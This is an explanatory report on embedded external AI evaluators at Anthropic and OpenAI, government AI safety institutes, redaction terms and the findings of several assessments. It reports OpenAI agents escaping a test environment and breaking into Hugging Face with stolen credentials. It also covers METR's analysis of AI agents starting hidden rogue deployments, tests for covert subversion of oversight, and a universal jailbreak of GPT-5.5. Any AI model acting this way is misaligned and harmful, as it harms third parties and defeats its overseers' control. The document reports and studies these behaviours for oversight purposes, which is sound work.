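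Deeper access also puts more secrets at risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team might see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or that an AI system might analyse material that nobody outside the company can see. AVERI has tried another approach with Google's Gemini, a double-blind test meant to protect both the company's secrets and the evaluator's. A developer that sees the test questions in advance can train its model to answer them, which makes the score worthless. The double-blind approach suits tests of a model better than investigations of a company, because an investigator usually doesn't know what to ask for until something odd turns up.

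### From short tests to embedding

Before 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a model briefly before its release, under a non-disclosure agreement. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show how restrictive these agreements could be. The evaluator, called a "Supplier", needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Whatever it learned from an unreleased model was OpenAI's confidential information, and so were the terms of the agreement, so it couldn't describe the conditions it had worked under without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo both published reports after such reviews.

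Evaluators also often had little time. In April 2025, METR reported that it had tested o3 for a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, and that it expected better performance with more effort. The published result was therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what o3 could do.

The argument for giving evaluators more access grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Apollo Research argued that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

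In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei considered this access the key to verifying any agreement among companies to pace their development, and said Anthropic would grant it regardless of what others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access on 12 September.

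Companies including Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to less. A company could arguably keep the accord's promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators by continuing the sort of pre-release testing it already did, so the accord is a weak standard for judging what came next.

Both sides then tried to settle the details. The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September. Four days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had named four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice in computer security, where publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding about a company's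 conduct, because nobody can exploit such a finding in the same way.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement covering six METR employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company had given them equipment and workspace in its offices. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reported that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic gave up the right to block them.

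METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October on the first assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

The terms for evaluators were changing while they worked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published 16 days later, drew on extensive non-public data.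 Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended significantly on it. This redaction right is much wider than the one in the October announcement, so the narrower October terms have yet to be tested in a published report.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, which it set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined assignment:

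- Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run it sets its own priorities. The two have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
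- Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), is helping to monitor and debug training runs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* disclose the terms that are most useful to compare with Anthropic's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details of Apollo's terms.

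| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts |
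| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

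The biggest difference is who decides what to investigate. METR's team at Anthropic can, at least in principle, pursue any question its work raises. At OpenAI, the assignment is set first and determines the access. Transluce can request more as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired that autumn, drew the same distinction when he objected to evaluators "being hired to do a specific job". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two groups of outside investigators.

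One advantage of a narrow assignment is that it can be precise. Apollo's four claims are specific enough to turn out false, whereas a general brief may produce only a vague statement of concern. Apollo and METR will also see checkpoints and records from training, which outsiders had been asking to see for years. OpenAI's head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, defended the programme on these grounds, saying that it gives deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. But a narrow assignment works well only if someone already knows where the problem is. In METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, the most useful discovery came from a question about training that Anthropic had at first answered wrongly.

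OpenAI's rules about talking to staff are also tighter. NPR reported that Apollo may speak freely only with employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx added that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

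Apollo can't publish what it learns from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs itself or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects readers from unverified claims, but it also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its employees have been saying, which may make them say less.

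Another of the terms in the table, which applies only to Transluce, may turn out to be the most important. Transluce will have access to at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it can't publish any results about internal-only models. If Apollo is right that some of the most severe risks arise before release, the public won't see Transluce's results on the models that matter most. The full report does go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can choose to act on unpublished findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee.

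Payment arrangements vary less. METR kept its usual terms at Anthropic, with free use of the models and no payment. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and lends it devices and desks. OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 was to offer every outside assessor compensation that never depended on results, though some declined it.

### How the terms compare with the evaluators' own demands

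The open letter set five minimum conditions, and Apollo had its own view of what was necessary. Neither company meets all of them, and OpenAI falls further short on the one the movement is named after.

That condition is access equivalent to what a company's highly privileged employees have. It includes the same systems, data and physical spaces as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, as well as candid one-on-one conversations. Anthropic's terms come close to this, but OpenAI's clearly don't. Mowshowitz found it plausible that OpenAI was living up to the accord, but concluded that it had not kept Altman's promise. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted less, and was careful to call the result a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. OpenAI didn't have to let Apollo in, and an evaluator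 that holds out for ideal terms may learn nothing. But each evaluator that accepts less also makes it easier for other companies to offer less.

Apollo Research refused to give up what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A year earlier, OpenAI's standard terms had made those conditions confidential. Transluce obtained a similar right and will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. These disclosures help readers tell when evidence is missing, even if they can't see it.

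AI Evaluator Forum wanted a time-limited redaction process that protects only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's announced categories are broadly similar. OpenAI's right to request the removal of "other non-public information" from Transluce's report is far broader, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. OpenAI has promised Apollo that it won't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This promise is worthwhile but hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding will often rest on confidential evidence.

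OpenAI better meets the demand for several evaluators with different expertise. It appointed four organisations at once, though all four are working on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The signatories wanted companies to let evaluators discuss where they disagree with one another and with company staff. METR now has a team looking at each company, which should allow some comparisons if confidentiality permits.

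Goodfire is an odd inclusion on the list because its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful and may catch problems that no auditor would, but it gives the public little independent judgement of OpenAI.

The remaining demand is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. A company can still retaliate against an evaluator it doesn't pay by withdrawing access. The letter covers only evaluators, not the company employees they depend on to explain what they are looking at. OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety staff that autumn, and all three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. Whatever the reason for the firings, they are unlikely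 to encourage other employees to be candid with outsiders.

OpenAI told its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, is a starting point, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. Whether that happens will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the first agreements.

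### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedding evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. The comparison is fair as a description of the daily work, since regulators station resident examiners inside the largest American banks to attend meetings and read internal documents year-round.

Bank examiners have much stronger legal powers than embedded evaluators. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, have a statutory right to examine all of a bank's affairs and can question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, the agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime. An embedded evaluator works under a contract, and can ask for a document and complain if the company refuses.

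Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company's staff. He is right about authority, since Anthropic's access came from a voluntary commitment, which a later management could abandon. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce both expire within months, so it could end them by declining to renew. Pulling out would embarrass either company, but that would do little to restrain a business that believes its survival is at stake.

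But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. In 2025, with much less access and no power to compel anything, METR got Anthropic to re-examine its training and revise its risk report. Regulators who have legal powers may also fail to use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them.

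Bank examiners and AI evaluators also differ in what they can tell the public. Bank examination reports are confidential by law, and a bank can't publish its own supervisory rating. This works because the regulator can act on a report without publishing it. An evaluator can't order a developer to do anything, so its influence depends on other people learning what it found, and redacting its findings can take away most of that influence.

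## What reaches the public from an evaluation

Two assessments that METR published in 2026 differed in how much important evidence companies removed before publication. METR says the companies in the Frontier Risk Report removed little that mattered to its conclusions. In a later study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

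### The Frontier Risk Report

The Frontier Risk Report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, copies of a model might secretly use the company's chips for a purpose nobody had assigned.

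Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models, with the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR also drew on system cards, other published research and its own tests of public models, as well as a separate red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, in which people played the attacker to find weaknesses in the company's defences.

METR boiled this down to six key facts and sorted them as a detective might:

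- Means: what harmful actions the agents could take.
- Motive: whether they might attempt such actions.
- Opportunity: whether an attempt could succeed, given the company's safeguards.

An agent needs means, motive and opportunity. One that is able and willing to copy itself to a hidden server still fails if somebody is watching the server. METR can study means and motive partly through its own experiments, but to assess opportunity it depends heavily on what a company says about its own monitoring.

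METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that within months agents could plausibly make such deployments substantially more robust, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### The terms METR accepted

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. They could suggest corrections, and METR made minor edits, but the companies had no right to approve or block the report. This gave METR more independence than earlier arrangements, under which it had needed companies' approval for certain reports.

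In return, METR let each company withdraw for any reason, and agreed not to announce the withdrawal, as long as the company had not yet approved any non-public information for the report. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether any others started and left. A company unhappy with its private report has the most reason to leave, so this option tends to make the industry look better in the published report than it is. If METR repeated the exercise, a withdrawal by one of the original four would be harder to hide, because readers would notice its absence.

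Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. Some details that supported key claims were removed without any note. The report doesn't list every redaction, so readers have only METR's opinion, stated at the top, that no other redacted information was important to the conclusions.

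METR chose to leave some things out. It wrote that its reliance on strong relationships with companies influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. It avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the four companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

The last admission sounds worse than it is, because any careful writer cuts weak claims. But the practice is neutral only if METR is just as quick to cut weak claims that flatter a company, and it has a reason to keep them because it needs companies to invite it back. The lack of comparisons probably matters more. Readers learn that the industry has a problem but not which of the four companies monitors its agents worst, so that company faces no more pressure than the others.

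### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

On 5 November, METR published the results of its eleven weeks inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the company's models are improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration comes from AI doing the research. If AI is speeding up its own development, people may have much less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour.

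The access was far deeper than in the spring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from training, the computing power spent in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

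The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores had grown since October 2025 with their growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reported these estimates:

| Quantity | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of the speed-up | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
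| Growth in AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval); 1.1 to 2.9 across other ways of doing the analysis |
| Growth in AECI, all developers' models | 1.4 times | none given |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | about 80% | "substantially uncertain" |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made about 23 months' worth of earlier progress in 12 months. The 80% in the last row is a share of the *extra* speed. If the company is moving twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then it would be moving at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, assuming the contributions simply add together.

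METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was and mean that much of the measured acceleration was not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparisons with those developers misleading.

METR's overall judgement applies only to "well-specified tasks", those with a clear goal. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, includes this limit, but its opening sentence states only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Someone who reads only that sentence gets a stronger claim than METR made.

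### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence that most informed them. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help other developers move faster.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the Frontier Risk Report, which gave no indication of some cuts. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, so some of its descriptions are vague.

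According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The redaction affects the most worrying part of the report. Outsiders can check the growth in AECI against other benchmark results, at least roughly, but they have no comparable way to check whether a bottleneck such as a shortage of computing power will soon slow Anthropic down, and that question matters more for what happens next.

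The study of Anthropic's research had the deepest access of these assessments but published the smallest share of its best evidence, because it relied on the company's own training data and forecasts, which competitors would want to see. The Frontier Risk Report could rely partly on experiments METR ran itself. As evaluators gain deeper access to companies, more of their reports will probably have to leave out their best evidence.

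Private access can improve what the public learns even when the private material stays private. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that an overall gain above two seemed plausible. The public version therefore made it seem more certain that the gain was below two.

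METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. It calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review of a section of the report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version alone could not have known how close the models were to that threshold.

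### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from a company's employees, and one such relationship is part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak and two other safety researchers.

The dispute began with the attack on Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had fired Korbak, who had dealt with METR, along with Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

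Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that three OpenAI safety researchers had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI's own account was less specific. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a spokesperson said an internal investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, and had found a pattern of misconduct.

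The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports both sides. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but had given no details, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

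The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something he was not supposed to. The evidence also doesn't establish that OpenAI fired all three for talking to METR, since only Korbak has described that as the reason. OpenAI could settle the matter by explaining what information the three shared and which rule this broke, but it has not. As with a redacted report, the public has the result of an investigation without the evidence, but here no outside evaluator has vouched for the result.

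### What readers can conclude without the evidence

Readers can assess an evaluator's argument for themselves when it publishes its evidence, but if it publishes only a conclusion, they have to ask how likely the evaluator was to reach that conclusion if the conclusion were true, and how likely if it were false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. If METR would report a doubling 80% of the time when it was real and 20% of the time when it was not, its report should raise the reader's confidence to 80%, because

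$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

If the reader suspects that METR is easily misled and would wrongly report a doubling half the time, the same report raises their confidence to only about 62%. The two cases differ only in the reader's opinion of METR, which is why the credibility of a heavily redacted report depends on the evaluator's reputation.

Some evidence supports trusting METR here. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and people are less likely to convince themselves of a result that surprises them. When METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research, it also judged the evidence inadequate to establish that the risk of catastrophe was very low, even though it agreed with that conclusion.

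Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed largely because of outside evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make, still found the conclusion inadequately supported. METR published both versions, which suggests that it was not trying only to please Anthropic.

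Other support for the November conclusions is weaker than it looks. Anthropic has seen all the redacted evidence and broadly agrees with them, but it had little reason to dispute them. Its chief executive had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and rapid progress is not obviously bad news for a company preparing to go public. Earlier estimates in Anthropic's system cards, of at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7, fit METR's 1.9 well, but they are not an independent check because they also come from Anthropic.

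Readers can safely infer that the redacted evidence did not lead METR to abandon its conclusion that progress had about doubled in speed, but not that all of it supported that conclusion. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it published only the argument it was allowed to make, and that the redacted material would make the case stronger. He may be right, since METR found that material more informative than most of what it published. But METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. According to Brinsa, the conclusion was the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it may not have been unanimous.

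Evaluators also need time to earn a good reputation, and secrecy slows this down. People learn to trust weather forecasters because they can compare the forecast with the weather. They may eventually be able to check METR's prediction that rogue deployments would become more robust in the same way, but its reading of Anthropic's internal data may never be checked unless Anthropic releases the data or lets somebody else examine it.

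On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report on the company and the report's redactions. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She refused the committee's request for the unredacted report or the omitted information, which she called highly commercially sensitive and potentially useful to other developers. She accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

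The two reasons are hard to separate, because someone who fears a race towards dangerous AI has good grounds for keeping research secrets from rivals, and so does someone who simply wants to win it. Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns about companies putting competition ahead of public safety. He also pointed out that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to refuse to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

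Byrne's argument is stronger, provided the committee can keep the material secure. Its members may struggle to interpret training data that METR's own researchers were uncertain about, but they could at least check that the redacted passages contain what METR's table describes. A second group of specialists could read the material in confidence and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

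## What government institute staff can and cannot do

Safety institute staff are in some ways well placed to give a second opinion on the evidence Anthropic redacts. They can get security clearance, taxpayers pay their salaries, and they have nothing to sell to AI companies. But UK AISI has no more legal right than METR to see what a company wants to keep private. Its staff also work for ministers, who decide what to do about their findings and sometimes whether to publish them.

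### Staff and money at UK AISI

The AI Security Institute says it was designed "like a startup in the government". It has £66 million a year, priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, and over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, put the total lower in May, at roughly 100 employees. Even that is about three times as many people as METR had. At the article's exchange rate, the institute's annual budget is about $88 million, almost nine times the $10 million or so that CAISI was due to receive in 2026.

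The AI Security Institute recruits from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. It pays staff below the senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, plus a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary. This is generous for a British civil servant but low for a leading AI researcher. Many staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers to do what some call a government "tour of duty". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts this recruitment among the institute's main successes. But people on a tour of duty eventually leave, so the institute has to keep finding replacements who will accept the same pay cut.

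Civil service rules make this harder. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures that frustrate staff. It also describes slow security clearance, which can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. Slow clearance is awkward for a body that recruits internationally, including Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards.

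### Working with classified information

The strongest reason to have evaluators inside government is their access to intelligence. In its first year, the AI Security Institute wrote that modelling a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might take them. For example, the most useful test of whether a model could help a terrorist group build a biological weapon would cover whichever step defeats such groups today. Government specialists may know that step from intelligence, whereas a nonprofit has to work it out from published science or ask people who can't tell it everything.

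The same information limits what they can publish. An evaluator who reports that a model fails at a particular step also tells the reader which step matters. According to The Star, the institute shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. METR could publish a table of the evidence that Anthropic had removed, but a government evaluator may be unable to describe what is missing because the description could help an attacker.

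Government clearance doesn't give the institute's staff access to a company's secrets either. The Star reported that they receive no information about how the top models are trained, but the institute claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be accurate if companies explain their safeguards and general methods but not the details of training. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic showed that those details can matter a great deal.

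### Working for ministers

Nonprofit evaluators are free to criticise government policy. British civil servants can't disclose official information without authority, and they speak on behalf of their ministers when they give evidence to a parliamentary committee. So UK AISI's leaders could not testify in the way that METR's and Apollo's leaders did to the US Senate.

In return, civil servants get a hearing. On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page warning, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and he read passages from it to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was accelerating development,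 and that how far it would go was highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

To his credit, Burnham chose to publish the letter, and did so on the afternoon he announced it. He also decided how to respond to the warning, and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a deal on AI in 2027. The directors supplied a judgement about the technology and its uncertainties, but the diplomacy was a political decision, which other politicians could have made differently on the same advice.

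In practice the line between advice and politics is less clear. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. In September she became its vice-chair and also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The following month the institute co-issued a press release promoting the government's new measures (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Someone who both runs tests and advises the prime minister can get a worrying result acted on quickly, but may find it harder to say in public that the government's measures aren't working. Nothing suggests that politics has distorted the institute's results, but readers have to allow for the possibility, as they do with METR, which depends on companies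 for access.

### The limits of UK AISI's powers

The institute has no power to make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. *Guardrails for growth*, published by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, states that the institute "is not a regulator". It lists three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The last is the most serious, because a company can give the institute everything it asks for, read its findings and release the model anyway.

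The institute also does not declare systems safe, because it has judged the science too young for that. Another, more practical reason is that companies would advertise a government certificate and cite it in court if the model later caused serious harm.

The institute has still achieved a lot by relying on companies' goodwill. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. Companies may also be more open with testers who can't fine them. Davies said companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back.

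But Anthropic could have left Britain off the list, as it did every other foreign government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this voluntary arrangement is already under threat. Ministers appear to agree that goodwill isn't enough. In October they proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A month later, the committee's report still listed the lack of statutory access as a gap.

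Such a law would help less than it seems to, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, where British inspectors have no power to enter offices. Britain could threaten to keep a company's products off its market, but ministers would decide whether to do so, weighing the threat against trade and relations with Washington. The evaluators would gain a right to test but no say over what happened next.

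### GPT-5.5 and the safeguards nobody outside could check

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows what voluntary testing achieves and what its limits are. Before the launch, OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI a version representative of the one it planned to release, and another that refused fewer requests for help with cyberattacks. Both institutes measured the model's hacking ability. CAISI also tested the model on biology, and UK AISI tried to bypass its safeguards.

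GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking exercises at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The margins of error were 12.9 and 19.8 percentage points, so the two ranges overlap. The institute judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on its short hacking tasks overall, though its lead was within the margin of error. It also tested the model on a simulated company network, where a successful attack takes 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had never completed it, and the best result by any model was three in ten.

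One success in ten attempts shows that the model can carry out the attack, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once it had got inside. The institute added that its simulation lacked many of the defences found in real networks, and that the model had failed on a second simulation, of an industrial control system. CAISI's specialists probed the model by hand and saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model.

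Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos because of its similar abilities. OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to keep the release safe. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added monitoring to catch those that got through, and reserved the riskiest uses for customers it had vetted.

The safeguards didn't work well enough at first. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But UK AISI could not verify that the final configuration was effective, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out, and OpenAI released the model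 anyway.

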